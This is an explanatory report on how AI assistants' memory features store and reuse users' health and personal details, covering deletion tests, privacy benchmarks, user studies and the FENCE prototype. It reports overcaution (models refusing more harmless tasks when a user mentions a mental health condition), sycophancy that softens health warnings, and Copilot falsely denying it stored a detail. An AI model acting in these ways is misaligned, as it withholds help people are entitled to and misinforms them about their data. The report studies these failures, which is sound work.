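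In the ordinary conversations, the fictional user mentioned the details while asking for help with something else, such as writing an email or finding medical information, and never asked the assistant to remember anything. Each fictional user had about 13 of these conversations, each 10 to 14 turns long. The researchers then questioned the assistant in each account before deleting anything, after deleting only the chats, and after deleting both the chats and the memory.

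The researchers deleted the chats but kept the memory before measuring storage, so that the assistant could not look up an old conversation. A detail counted as stored if it appeared at least once on the memory page, in the answer to "What do you remember about me?", or in a correct answer to a question about that detail alone.

This test is generous because it counts a detail as stored if ChatGPT reveals it even once. Under direct questioning, ChatGPT revealed 71% of the details at least once, but any single question succeeded only 35% of the time. If a user asks once about an old diagnosis and ChatGPT says it remembers nothing, that answer is therefore only weak evidence that the diagnosis isn't stored.

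### What came back, and what the memory pages showed

The table shows the results for the ordinary conversations as shares of the 83 details. The last column and Replika's total follow from the gaps and averages the researchers report.

| Assistant | Stored, by any measure | On the memory page | Revealed when asked what it remembers | Revealed when asked about each detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% |
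| Replika | About 59% | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | None | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | None | 16.9% | 30.1% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% |

ChatGPT stored 91% of the health details. It also stored every detail in the category for painful events, which includes drug rehabilitation and domestic violence, and in the category that includes self-harm and suicidal thoughts. If OpenAI was still training ChatGPT not to save health details unprompted, as its page on the yearly recap implied, the training made little difference in these accounts. The accounts were unusual, though, because the fictional users did little except disclose personal facts. About a third of the real donors in Dash and colleagues' study had a health entry.

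Claude stored the least, though it kept every financial detail. Anthropic announced its health exclusion on 25 August, after the tests had ended, so these results cannot show whether the exclusion works.

ChatGPT's memory page showed only about half of what the researchers could find by any method. Claude's memory page and direct questions to Claude each produced 21 of the 26 details found in total, so at least five details came up only in answers. Asking the assistant was also unreliable. In one case, Copilot denied storing a user's date of birth, then revealed it in response to a different prompt. Some details about self-harm appeared only when the researchers requested a task that called for them.

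Jarin and colleagues attribute the gap to internal memory that users cannot inspect, but they could observe only the assistant's answers. They mention a waiting period only for the tests that followed full deletion, so some of the apparently hidden details may have come from recently deleted chats that the assistant was still using.

### Pasted text that contains "remember"

People often paste an email or a document into an assistant and ask it to summarize or reword the text. The researchers trained another set of accounts with requests like these, using text that contained the personal details along with words such as "remember". The fictional user wanted only help with the text, but an assistant could mistake those words for an instruction to save it. If Ruth pasted in a friend's message saying "remember you're seeing the therapist on Friday" and asked how to reply, an assistant could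 also save the appointment by mistake.

The share of details stored rose from 40% to 65% in Copilot, from 31% to 47% in Claude and from 34% to 45% in Gemini. It rose by less than four percentage points in ChatGPT, which had already stored most of them, and fell in Replika. The wording may not explain the whole increase, because the pasted text also put the details in one message instead of spreading them over a conversation.

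ChatGPT acknowledged saving 80% of the health details in the pasted text, Copilot 77% and Claude 3%, although Microsoft said in its FAQ at the time that Copilot did not remember sensitive data. An acknowledgment does not prove that the assistant saved the detail, but the researchers later found health details in Copilot's memory that it had not saved from the ordinary conversations. Copilot's filter apparently either did not recognize these details or let them through because the text looked like a request from the user.

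### What remained after deletion

Jarin and colleagues deleted the chats and the memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. They report that all five products showed post-deletion leakage, in which an assistant reveals a fact after the user has deleted the memory that held it. The table compares how often the assistants answered direct questions correctly before and after the researchers deleted the memory. The "before" figures were measured after the chats had been deleted, and Replika's again come from the averages.

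| Assistant | Ordinary conversations: before | After | Pasted text: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Replika | About 26% | 13.4% | About 21% | 17.8% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |

When the researchers also counted indirect prompts and averaged the results across both account types, the rates were 17.8% for ChatGPT, 15.4% for Replika, 10.4% for Copilot, 3.7% for Gemini and 2.1% for Claude.

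Some of the leaked facts were those people would most want to erase. ChatGPT still revealed a history of ulcerative colitis, drug use and experiences of harassment. Copilot revealed an eating disorder. Replika answered questions about mental health correctly in roughly 69% of attempts after the ordinary conversations and in all attempts after the pasted text. It also revealed self-harm and, in the accounts with pasted text, suicidal thoughts.

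Deletion made almost no difference in Copilot accounts with ordinary conversations but removed nearly everything in the others. The cause is unclear. It could be a delayed or failed deletion on some accounts, or a change Microsoft made to the product during the two months of testing.

### How far to trust the deletion result

Two days may have been too short a wait. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to erase deleted chats, and Google warns that some changes take days to affect Gemini's answers. The leaks could have stopped within the month, but nobody checked later. Still, the 30-day limit is for erasing chats from OpenAI's systems, and a user who has deleted a diagnosis would reasonably expect ChatGPT to stop mentioning it well before then.

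Google's instructions described an option to delete all of Gemini's memories, but the test accounts didn't have it, so the researchers deleted the chat history instead. This makes Gemini's low rate more impressive, although Gemini had revealed little to begin with.

Lucky guesses could also look like leaks. To limit this, the researchers chose rare but plausible values and used GPT-2, an early language model, to check that these were less predictable than common alternatives. This works well for a name or an unusual disease, but less well for marital status or general state of mind, which have only a few likely answers. Because Replika is a companion app, it may also accept the premise of a question about the user's troubles. The study describes no control accounts that had never received the facts. Such accounts would have shown how often each assistant guesses correctly.

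Asking the questions might itself have caused further leaks. If memory was on at the time, an answer that revealed a fact became part of a new chat, which the assistant could then use to answer the next question about that fact.

The language model GPT-4.1 graded the answers and matched human labels on 99% of a sample of 500. A 1% error rate matters little for ChatGPT's leak rate of 26.7%, but it is larger than Claude's 0.6%. The study is therefore weak evidence that anything leaked in Claude's ordinary conversations.

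Grading errors can't explain a rate as high as ChatGPT's, and ulcerative colitis is not an obvious guess. The results are good evidence that deletion can fail to take full effect within two days, but much weaker evidence that facts stay permanently. The products have also changed since the tests. Claude was still using its old summary, and Microsoft replaced its Copilot app in August. The free ChatGPT accounts probably ran on the older memory too, because paying users got the rebuilt version first.

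### Stored facts in messages to other people

A stored fact can do harm even when nobody asks for it. In a further test, Jarin and colleagues had Gemini write and send emails. Gemini included 59 of the 83 personal details at least once, among them emergency treatment after a miscarriage and drinking to the point of blackouts. The prompts were meant to draw out such details, so the test shows that these disclosures are possible but not what happens in response to ordinary requests.

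*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested models by asking them to write ordinary messages, such as a loan application or a note to a landlord, on behalf of ten fictional people with an average of 147 stored facts each. Each person had about 46 tasks. For a typical task, about seven of the facts were necessary to share and 84 were inappropriate. GPT-5 made these judgments in three roles, one protective of privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned. The researchers scored only the pairs of fact and task on which all three roles agreed, so the violations should be fairly clear.

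The violation rate is the share of a person's facts that a model revealed inappropriately at least once across all tasks, with five attempts at each. Completeness is the share of necessary facts that the model included. GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate, 14.8%, but included only 44% of the necessary facts. Violation rate and completeness were 25.1% and 57% for GPT-5, 44.4% and 59% for Claude Sonnet 4, and 69.1% and 58% for the open model Qwen-3 32B. All of these models are now more than a year old.

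The violation rate rises with use even if the model is careful each time. If a model has a chance p of revealing a particular fact in any one message, its chance of revealing the fact at least once in n messages is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1%, this comes to 33% after 40 messages. GPT-5's measured violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when it tried each task five times. The 9.6% is closer to everyday use, since people usually ask for a message once. They can also read a draft before sending it, unless the assistant sends emails by itself.

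Several of the violations involved health. A message to a financial aid office mentioned a higher dose of blood pressure medicine, and one to a bank gave the applicant's weight before and after a diet. Financial details also reached medical recipients, as when an emergency department received details of a withheld bonus.

The set-up probably made violations more likely, because the memories came with an instruction, copied from ChatGPT's own template, that the model should consider them in its response. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that much of the released dataset lacks labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce, and that many of the memories make sense only when read together.

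### Stored facts in answers to the user

Ruth's problem in September was different because the assistant used the entry in advice to Ruth herself. *PersistBench* tests 18 models for this kind of use. In 200 of its cases, a stored fact from one part of the user's life is irrelevant to a question about another. The fact distorted the median model's answer in 53% of these cases. Another 200 cases test sycophancy, meaning unjustified agreement with what the user believes or wants to hear. For instance, a stored belief that "natural" remedies are safer might soften a warning about mixing herbs with medicines. The median failure rate in the sycophancy cases was 97.8%.

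These rates are a poor guide to how often such failures happen in daily life, because the researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a case as failed if any one of three answers was bad. The memories do seem to cause many of the failures, since swapping them at random between cases cut leakage failures to between a half and a twelfth of their original level. Among the sycophancy cases, those about health had the lowest average failure rate, but it was still 89%, and there were only 17 of them.

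GPT-5.2 failed in 4% of cases where the stored facts were irrelevant, compared with 18% for Claude Opus 4.5. But when a stored fact was useful, GPT-5.2 failed to use it properly in 23% of cases, compared with 2% for Claude Opus 4.5. A user with a penicillin allergy might therefore prefer Claude Opus 4.5, while Ruth might prefer GPT-5.2.

Misusing a stored health fact can also delay care. *MemEvoBench* includes cases where the assistant recalls its earlier reassurance and uses it to play down symptoms that have since worsened.

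Personal facts in memory can affect a model's answers even to questions that have nothing to do with the user. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding, with and without a profile of the user in memory. In one question, a man called Kevin unexpectedly gets a promotion, and the right answer is that he feels joy, whoever the user is. Adding a profile changed the scores of 11 models significantly, nearly always for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 91% to 80% when the profile described a privileged user and to 77% when it described a disadvantaged one. The profiles covered money, family and social connections, so the study doesn't show how much a health entry would affect the scores.

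The closest test of a stored mental health entry is Yildirim's comparison of the same tasks with and without the sentence "I have a mental health condition." The sentence lowered scores and made several models refuse more often. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of harmless tasks with no self-description, 38.1% with one that mentioned a job and hobbies, and 46.0% with one that also mentioned the condition. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 19.3%, 27.8% and 32.4%. The baseline rates are high because the tasks are harmless versions of malicious ones and resemble requests a model should refuse.

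In a small follow-up with three models, Yildirim replaced the sentence with one about a physical disability or a chronic illness, and the same effects did not consistently appear. Models may therefore react to mental health in particular. If so, Ruth's entry could keep her from getting help that she would still get with an entry about asthma. None of these experiments compared a commercial assistant's advice to a real user before and after it stored a health entry.

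### Could filtering at use replace exclusion at writing?

An assistant could keep Ruth's panic attacks out of career advice by not storing them, or by storing them and filtering what it uses. The advantage of filtering is that the assistant can read each new question before deciding what to use. It could ignore the panic attacks when Ruth asks about the promotion and recall them if she asks about a new medicine.

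*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) compared an assistant that used its memory with one that did not. A language model played 300 users, based on United States census records, who each talked to an assistant over 80 sessions. The researchers then measured how many of 24 personal attributes, including disability and health insurance, another reader could infer from the accumulated notes. The notes revealed more when the assistant used its memory. The assistant would mention or assume something from an earlier session, the user would confirm it or let it pass, and the assistant would record it more firmly.

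A short instruction not to state or assume such attributes unless the user raised them broke much of this cycle. In one version of the experiment, with Qwen3.8-27B as the assistant, the instruction cut the share of correct inferences from 62% to 52%, close to the 51% without memory. Helpfulness fell only from 4.2 to 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.0 without memory. Removing personal attributes from the notes before storing them also protected privacy, but the assistant lost most of its ability to follow on from earlier conversations.

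This is the best evidence for filtering at use, but it is only weak evidence against excluding health details. The researchers removed traces of all 24 attributes, including age, job and home area, which come up in many kinds of requests. A rule that removed only health details would probably reduce usefulness much less. Even with the instruction in place, the notes still revealed about half of the attributes, because filtering changes what an assistant brings up but does not erase what the user has already said.

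Other ways of filtering have done worse. *PersistBench* tested a filter that passed on only the memories whose wording closely resembled the question. At the strictest setting tested, failures from irrelevant facts fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but the models failed to use helpful memories 97% of the time. Using a separate language model to choose the relevant memories reduced failures from irrelevant facts to 31% and raised failures to use helpful ones from 19% to 27%, but hardly affected sycophancy. The paper concludes that the most effective remedy is to keep unsuitable memories from being stored or reused indiscriminately.

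In *CIMemories*, prompts that urged GPT-5 to protect privacy made it reveal less of everything, including facts that the message needed. Judging relevance is hard for current methods. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports that mainstream models were 40 to 90 percentage points less accurate than people at deciding when and how to apply a stored preference.

Training can improve that judgment. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a method that kept a small model's violations on *CIMemories* below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the same model before training. But later training can unintentionally undo this improvement. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), further training a model to be helpful may lead it to include stored details where they do not belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Companies update their models often, so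 they would need to test a filter that relies on the model's judgment after every update, whereas details that were never stored would not require this testing.

*Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also compares the two stages. The system answered questions with 100% accuracy when it screened facts before storing them and 93.8% when it screened them at use. The experiment did not measure privacy, so it does not show that exclusion protects people better. The percentages are also consistent with a test of very few questions, so the difference may come down to one or two answers.

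A stronger argument for exclusion is that filtering leaves the fact in storage, where a data leak or a failed deletion can still expose it. Violations also rose steadily when Mireshghallah and colleagues added more inappropriate facts to a model's memory and kept the necessary ones constant, while the messages became no more complete. Excluding a passing crisis removes a risk with little loss of usefulness, because the crisis seldom helps with later questions. Storing the fact and filtering its use makes more sense for an allergy.

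But excluding health entries from memory cannot stop an assistant from inferring a health fact by combining several harmless ones. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents 288 constructed cases of this kind. In one example, a user mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. Later, a public directory shows that the code stands for a counseling program at a named clinic. While helping with an ordinary task such as a packing list, the assistant might then reveal that the user is in counseling, and where and when.

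Yang and colleagues tested six memory systems with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and told it not to volunteer private facts that the task did not need. It still stated the whole secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. A case counted only if at least two of three answers stated the whole secret. The rate rose to 22.9% when the model received the full text of the old conversations instead of stored memories. This result is relevant to Claude's search of past chats, for which Anthropic has stated no health exclusion. A more capable model might behave differently, since Qwen3.5-9B completed no more than about a fifth of the tasks.

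## Whether people know about, check and use the controls

Jarin and colleagues knew where to find each product's delete buttons and used all of them. An ordinary user has to know that the assistant saves memories, check what it has saved, and delete what they don't want. To keep a health question out of memory from the start, the user has to open a temporary chat before asking it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could count how many people take each of these steps, but none seems to have published such counts. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from what people told researchers about their own habits.

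Donated records are less useful for studying whether people know about, check and use the controls than for studying what ChatGPT stored. OpenAI keeps temporary chats out of a user's history, so exports of that history should not contain them. Deleted chats are also missing, and the messages that researchers analysed don't show whether someone opened the memory page.

The records contain one sign of people managing memory. Dash and colleagues detected apparent requests from 25 donors, most of whom presumably knew that ChatGPT could remember things. The other 40 donors with memory entries may also have known but had nothing to ask for.

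### Knowing that memory exists

The lowest figures for awareness come from 2024, the year ChatGPT gained saved memories. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 people on a Chinese university campus for *Ghost of the past*. Their average age was about 23, and all but one had used ChatGPT. Twenty-eight did not know that assistants used memories in later replies, and 30 had not noticed the message that appears when an assistant saves one. Only five understood how memory carries over between conversations.

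The paper reports that 28 of the 40 people were unaware of memory use, then calls the same 28 "aware", so its counts are not entirely reliable. The first version fits the rest of the results better, but if the second is right, only 12 were unaware. Awareness has probably risen since then because memory has become a standard feature of the main assistants, but nobody seems to have repeated the count.

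People who know about memory can still misunderstand it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, most of them students, for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*. Some believed that memory lasted only as long as one chat window, so they would have little reason to open a temporary chat. Others thought memory meant that the company trained its model on their chats, which could make deleting an entry seem pointless.

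In *AI Never Forgets*, Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users about the same feature. Taheri and colleagues cite it as one of several studies in which people liked being remembered but didn't fully know what ChatGPT stored. In their own study of 12 disabled adults, one participant learned only during the interview that assistants have memory.

A larger survey had a similar result, though it covered data handling in general. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, from August 2026, 43% of people were unaware of six basic facts about how companies store, review or disclose chats. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so it has a commercial interest in that result.

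Notices do not reliably alert people that something has been saved. In January 2026 ChatGPT's notice was a short line, "Updated saved memory", with a link to the memory page. One of Taheri's participants said, "I don't really notice when AI does save stuff to memory." This could be a problem for Claude, which relies on notices to let users review the sensitive topics they have allowed it to save. Those users chose the setting, so they may watch for the notices more closely than the students did.

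### Looking at what is stored, and deleting it

In the 2024 study, 35 of the 40 participants had never opened the memory page, which the researchers describe as hard to find. Of the five who had, three deleted everything and two kept everything, although the page is designed for keeping some entries and removing others.

Zhang and colleagues first report that none of the 40 participants had noticed private information in the stored memories without prompting, and later that 36 had not, so at most four had. They also list health among the kinds of information that participants "frequently deleted". This presumably describes what participants said they would delete, since only three had deleted anything, and those three had deleted everything. Thirty-six participants said they needed to be able to change memories themselves, which ChatGPT already allowed.

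Later interviews include similar cases. A participant in the 2025 study by Zhang, Ma and colleagues had switched memory on and "never opened the management interface". One of Taheri's participants had never checked memory, and another called the settings "quite buried". But a third participant, who does research for clients, occasionally asks each assistant what information it has about them, finds the answers about 90% right and corrects the rest. One assistant had recorded a client's details as the participant's own.

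Since most of these interviews, ChatGPT has started showing a summary by default instead of the list of entries, as Zaman and Hoque note. People may be more willing to read a summary than a long list, but even a careful reader could miss a diagnosis that the summary leaves out.

Deleting whole chats seems to be much more common than deleting memories. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 354 US adults who used a chatbot for emotional or social support at least monthly. Three quarters of them used ChatGPT for this. The researchers showed each person four of nine privacy and security controls found in popular chatbots, so about 157 people saw each one. The table gives the share of those people who said they had already used each control in connection with emotional conversations.

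| Control | Share who said they had used it |
|---|---|
| Deleting selected conversations | 46% |
| Using a chatbot without logging in | 35% |
| Deleting the account and all its data | 25% |
| Opting out of model training | 14% |
| Processing on the user's own device | 4% |

These are the best usage figures available for people who discuss distress with chatbots, although people may misremember what they did. The figures also cover deleting chats rather than memory entries. A memory entry can outlast its chat, so some people who deleted a painful conversation may have left its contents in memory while believing they were gone.

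### Temporary chats

There seem to be no public figures on how many people use temporary chats, or how often they open one to ask about health. The 2026 survey asked participants about their experience with privacy controls, but the results Kwesi and colleagues discuss don't include how many people used anonymous chats or switched memory off.

Interviews offer only scattered examples of people using controls. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, spoke to 21 adults in the United States who used general chatbots for mental health support. Ten tried to protect themselves, mostly by leaving out names and dates. One asked the chatbot to treat her problems as those of a woman in a book. A few took technical measures, such as using a VPN, muting the laptop's microphone or opting out of training. The paper does not list temporary chats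 among the protective measures, although OpenAI had introduced them before the interviews took place in August and September 2024.

Two of Taheri's participants checked and corrected what assistants remembered, and their methods included temporary chats. Another used ChatGPT without an account so that it could not build a profile of them, and explained their conditions again each time. One person in the 2025 Chinese study wished for a "browser-like incognito window", apparently unaware that ChatGPT already had something similar.

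Even people with access to OpenAI's former ChatGPT Health space held most of their health conversations elsewhere, which suggests that many people do not think about the right place to ask before they ask about their health. This is only a loose guide to how people use temporary chats. The Health space kept a record of the conversation and a temporary chat does not, which makes a temporary chat less convenient but more attractive to someone with something to hide.

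Research on website privacy offers another comparison, and much of it recorded what people did. Zhang and colleagues collect several results on how many people open privacy policies. On Yahoo's site in 2002, 0.3% of users read the policy, rising to only 1% after a public controversy over privacy. In an experiment with an invented search engine, none of the 120 participants opened the policy. In two other studies, 26% opened it in the one with a simulated social network, and about 20% did in the one with a survey.

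The 2025 paper by Kwesi and colleagues cites research showing that the vast majority of people leave privacy settings unchanged, and that many abandon a protective technology once it requires extra effort. A memory page is shorter than a privacy policy and is about the reader, so more people might look at it out of curiosity. A temporary chat is more like a privacy setting, because the user has to choose it in advance and gets no immediate benefit.

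### Relief from repetition, and facts in the wrong place

People who rarely use the controls can still be unhappy with how memory works. Taheri's participants complained about it, even though seven of the 12 welcomed having an assistant carry facts about their disability or body into later chats. One was pleased that an assistant remembered their weight when they discussed medication doses. Memory also makes an assistant easier to use for people who type slowly.

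But stored facts also turned up where they did not belong. One participant, who uses a power wheelchair, had told an assistant that caregivers prepare things in the morning. Whenever the assistant suggested a glass of water before bed, it added a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap, even when none were there. The same person had set up a separate persona in Gemini to discuss nutrition. When they asked ordinary Gemini where to go for dinner with a friend, it replied that a place did not fit their diet. Another participant kept getting warnings they had not asked for about losing disability benefits.

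These cases are milder than the failures in the controlled tests, but they happened to real users. An interview study also includes only the cases that people noticed, so it would miss an assistant that used a fact without mentioning it, as Ruth's did.

The interviewer suggested a control on each message that would let the user decide whether the assistant remembered it. Eight participants discussed the idea and four declined it. The wheelchair user said they could not define in advance when a fact would be relevant. Another said they would never use such a control because they did not notice when the assistant saved things.

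The first objection also applies to temporary chats. When Ruth asked about sleeping pills in March, she could not have known that her choice of chat might affect the answer to a question about a promotion in September. She might reasonably have wanted the assistant to remember her panic attacks for another purpose, such as preparing for a doctor's appointment.

Visibility was more popular, and all five participants who discussed a record of what the assistant stores, or of where the facts in an answer come from, liked the idea. One called the ability to see and delete memories "a safety net". Another wanted the assistant to say which earlier remark it was relying on and why it had brought that remark up. *What should AI forget?* (2026), the paper on the FENCE prototype, cites research that similarly found users judged a chatbot with memory more favorably when they could see the memory.

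Time limits also had some support. One participant proposed different limits for different kinds of information, such as forgetting a project once it was over, and a one-year maximum on what the company keeps. A second would not want anything medical saved. A third did not mind an assistant knowing about skin problems but might not want it to remember questions about "feminine health". A single setting for all health information would not let users make that distinction.

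Only a few people made each of these points, and they were mostly reacting to designs the interviewer had described. Taheri and colleagues therefore present time limits as a proposal to test.

People who use chatbots for emotional support disagree more sharply about what the chatbot should remember. For *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), Zheng, Gui and colleagues recruited 22 people with moderate to high loneliness, who created their own support chatbots and used them for seven to ten days. When asked afterwards about their ideal chatbot, six wanted it to forget conversations with negative content so that these would not come up again. Another six wanted it to remember everything, and one argued that a real relationship cannot consist only of good moments.

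One of the six who wanted negative content removed suggested a compromise in which users could block certain memories for a while and bring them back later. The participant reasoned that people change, and someone who is cheerful today may be discouraged tomorrow. Some memory designs offer similar reversible blocking, but in those the system, rather than the user, decides when to block a memory. The researchers did not build or test the participant's idea. The even split shows that no single default would suit everyone, and that some people would regard automatic expiry of a painful conversation as a loss.

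### Who should do the work

Critics of relying on user controls argue that these controls make people responsible for protecting themselves when they are least able to do so. The 2025 interviews by Kwesi and colleagues support this. One participant said that "someone in crisis isn't going to stop and think to enable a VPN". Eleven of the 21 participants took no precautions. Seven of those 11 recognized that sharing could harm them but felt that immediate relief mattered more. About half of all participants had left basic privacy settings unchanged, in some cases settings that they said would make them more comfortable.

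Nine of the 21 wanted the chatbot to recognize conversations about mental health and offer privacy options, such as a warning or a temporary chat. Users would then not have to think of the option themselves, but they would still have to decide during a crisis, and they would get the offer only if the system recognized the subject. If the prompt appears after someone has described a panic attack, it is too late to keep that description out of the saved chat, unless the system can make the whole conversation temporary at that point.

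Many people do value having controls. In the 2026 survey, 227 of the 354 participants said that being able to choose what stays was essential to their willingness to use a chatbot for support. About a third (116) said that privacy controls, especially deletion, let them speak more honestly. Some wanted to delete conversations for their own sake, not to hide them from anyone. One did not want "the reminder of feeling bad when I am in a better place", and another worried about building up a "cringe archive".

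The survey also compared the controls with one another. Participants imagined a new chatbot with one control and rated, on a seven-point scale, how it would change their willingness to use the chatbot, their sense of protection and how helpful they expected it to be. A statistical model then compared each control with the option to delete selected conversations. It estimates a coefficient β for each control, and the odds ratio is

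odds ratio = e^β

For switching memory on or off, β for willingness was −0.918, an odds ratio of 0.40. This means the odds of a person rating this control above any given point on the scale were 40% of the odds for deletion. If half of people rated deletion 6 or higher, about 29% would rate the memory switch that high. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from deletion.

| Control | Willingness to use the chatbot | Sense of protection | Expected helpfulness |
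|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the account and all data | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.74 |
| Anonymous chat | 0.71 | 0.62* | 0.81 |
| Switching memory on or off | 0.40* | 0.32* | 0.93 |
| Extra identity check at login | 0.40* | 1.05 | 0.57* |

Kwesi and colleagues sometimes write that a control "decreased" willingness, but the ratios show only that respondents rated it lower than deletion. Respondents may still have preferred a chatbot with a memory switch to one without. The survey defined an anonymous chat as one the user can keep out of the account's history. This is close to a temporary chat, but the definition does not mention memory.

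The effort of the extra login check can outweigh its protection. People thought the check protected them about as well as deletion did, but it made them less willing to use the chatbot. One participant wrote that logging in "takes up a lot more energy when you're depressed". Participants were responding to imagined situations and were probably calm at the time, so the survey may understate how much effort matters in a real crisis.

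Timing helps reconcile the burden argument with the survey. A person can delete a conversation days later, when they feel better, but must choose a temporary chat before they start. This probably explains part of deletion's appeal. It also makes deletion a more realistic control for someone in distress, provided they remember to do it and it works.

About a third of the survey's participants (121) questioned whether the controls would work as promised, and 40 people expected the controls to make them more open but doubted that the controls would protect them. One in six thought that no control could offer meaningful protection. These doubts seem reasonable, because Jarin and colleagues found that ChatGPT still revealed facts two days after deletion.

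Trusting a control may put people at greater risk because it can lead them to share more. Kwesi and colleagues cite earlier research on this "control paradox", in which people who feel in control of their information disclose more of it. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), an interview study of AI companion users, some participants felt more in control of how the companion saw them. One found it "a lot easier to feel comfortable and share, or even overshare". If someone describes a crisis in detail because they can delete the chat, but a memory entry made from it remains after deletion, they are worse off than if they had not trusted the delete button.

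The controls are still worth keeping because some people need them urgently. One survey participant gave the example of domestic violence survivors, who have to find support and then erase the traces before a partner searches the device. The burden that controls place on users is a much stronger argument against making them the main protection for health details, as OpenAI and Google now do, than against offering them at all. The evidence on whether people know about the controls and check what is stored is old and comes from small groups, but it gives no reason to think that most people will find and remove an unwanted entry.

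Taheri's participants with the most technical experience did the most work to keep facts where they belonged, using separate accounts, personas and regular checks. Even they often found it too much. The wheelchair user, who had worked in software for 15 years, decided that teaching the assistant when to mention caregivers was not worth the effort, and now scrolls past the line about the bottle cap.

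## Prototype safeguards tested with users

The wheelchair user gave up on teaching the assistant because the work never ended. Researchers have built prototypes that hand some of this work to software. FENCE applies a rule that the user sets once. MemoAnalyzer shows people what an assistant could infer from its memory of them, and Attribution Shield rewords a question before the assistant receives it. Small groups of people tried FENCE and MemoAnalyzer. No users tried Attribution Shield, which researchers tested on donated questions.

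### What people wanted an assistant to forget

*What should AI forget?*, the October 2026 paper on FENCE, begins with a survey of 146 US adults. Each described at least one time when they had told an assistant something and later wanted it to forget, for a total of 179 incidents. The survey excluded people with no such experience, so it shows what people regret sharing but not how common that regret is.

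Some people had shared more than they meant to because they were distressed, drunk or short of sleep. Others had to share personal details to get advice about a relationship, their mental health or a legal problem. A warning not to share personal information would have helped neither group much.

The researchers sorted the incidents into 15 categories. Seven resemble subjects that privacy laws and company rules often protect: identifying details, health, finances, legal proceedings, sex and reproduction, ethnic background, and political or religious beliefs. The other eight are emotional vulnerability (such as loneliness, shame or despair), negative self-image, traumatic events, romantic relationships, family matters, conflict with friends or colleagues, stigmatized activities such as drug use, and anything that could harm a career. Two researchers labelled the incidents independently and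 agreed well (a kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The last 50 participants recruited added no new category.

These categories cover cases that a rule about health would miss. If Ruth had written only that her partner had gone and she kept crying at her desk, her message would fit the categories for emotional vulnerability and romantic relationships. A message about a violent partner would count as a traumatic event. Anthropic's topic exclusion names none of these three categories. The health category is fairly narrow, because the researchers told the classifier to leave out ordinary stress and anxiety and put pregnancy and addiction under other headings. A user who protected only health could therefore still find a remark about drinking in memory.

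### One message through FENCE

In the paper's example, a user writes about a recent breakup and asks whether to seek medical help. FENCE handles the message in these steps:

1. During setup, before any of this happens, the user chooses which categories to protect. All 15 are on unless the user turns some off.
2. A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, runs on the same machine as the app and checks the message against the categories. It finds three: emotional vulnerability, romantic relationships and health.
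3. One match with a protected category is enough, so FENCE puts the whole conversation into its "vanishing" state, which keeps it out of memory.
4. Google's Gemini writes the reply from the full conversation and any older memories, so the advice can still take the breakup into account.
5. A banner above the message box names the three categories and lets the user change the state.
6. After 24 hours, FENCE removes the conversation from the user's history and deletes it from the app's database. The user can extend this to three days or a week.

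The banner lets the user switch the conversation to "protected", which keeps it in the history but out of memory, or to "normal", which also allows it into memory.

Unlike a temporary chat in ChatGPT or Claude, FENCE can start protecting a conversation partway through. Someone who described panic attacks in the sixth message of a chat about work would get protection at that point without asking for it. The paper does not explain what happens to any memories already created from the first five messages.

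The 24-hour default won't suit everyone. The user in the example might want the conversation for a doctor's appointment next week, but would have one day to notice the banner and act on it. Someone hiding a conversation from a violent partner can't wait a day, so they would still have to delete it by hand.

Every message goes to Google's Gemini, and when the countdown ends, FENCE deletes only its own copy, not anything Google holds. The researchers deliberately left out risks from the provider, such as data breaches and training on chats, and focused on what the assistant remembers and what other people could see in the user's account.

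### How often the classifier is right

To test the classifier, three researchers decided which of the 15 categories applied to each of 1,300 messages, and the majority view was taken as correct. The messages included 50 invented ones and 20 from real users for each category, plus 250 that contained nothing sensitive. In the table, recall is the share of correct labels that a model found, and precision is the share of the model's labels that were correct.

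| Model | Can run on the user's own machine? | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Yes | 79.6% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, used in FENCE | Yes | 81.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | 93.1% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | No | 94.4% | 66.4% |

FENCE's model missed about 18% of the labels, and about a third of the labels it gave were wrong. But FENCE protects a conversation as soon as any one category matches, so a miss matters less when a message fits several protected categories. If the errors were independent, the model would miss all three categories in the breakup message 0.6% of the time.

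False alarms add up. The paper's figures imply that the model wrongly assigns any given category to about 4.5% of the messages that don't belong in it. With all 15 categories on, and again assuming independent errors, the chance that a harmless message sets off at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.045)^15 ≈ 50%

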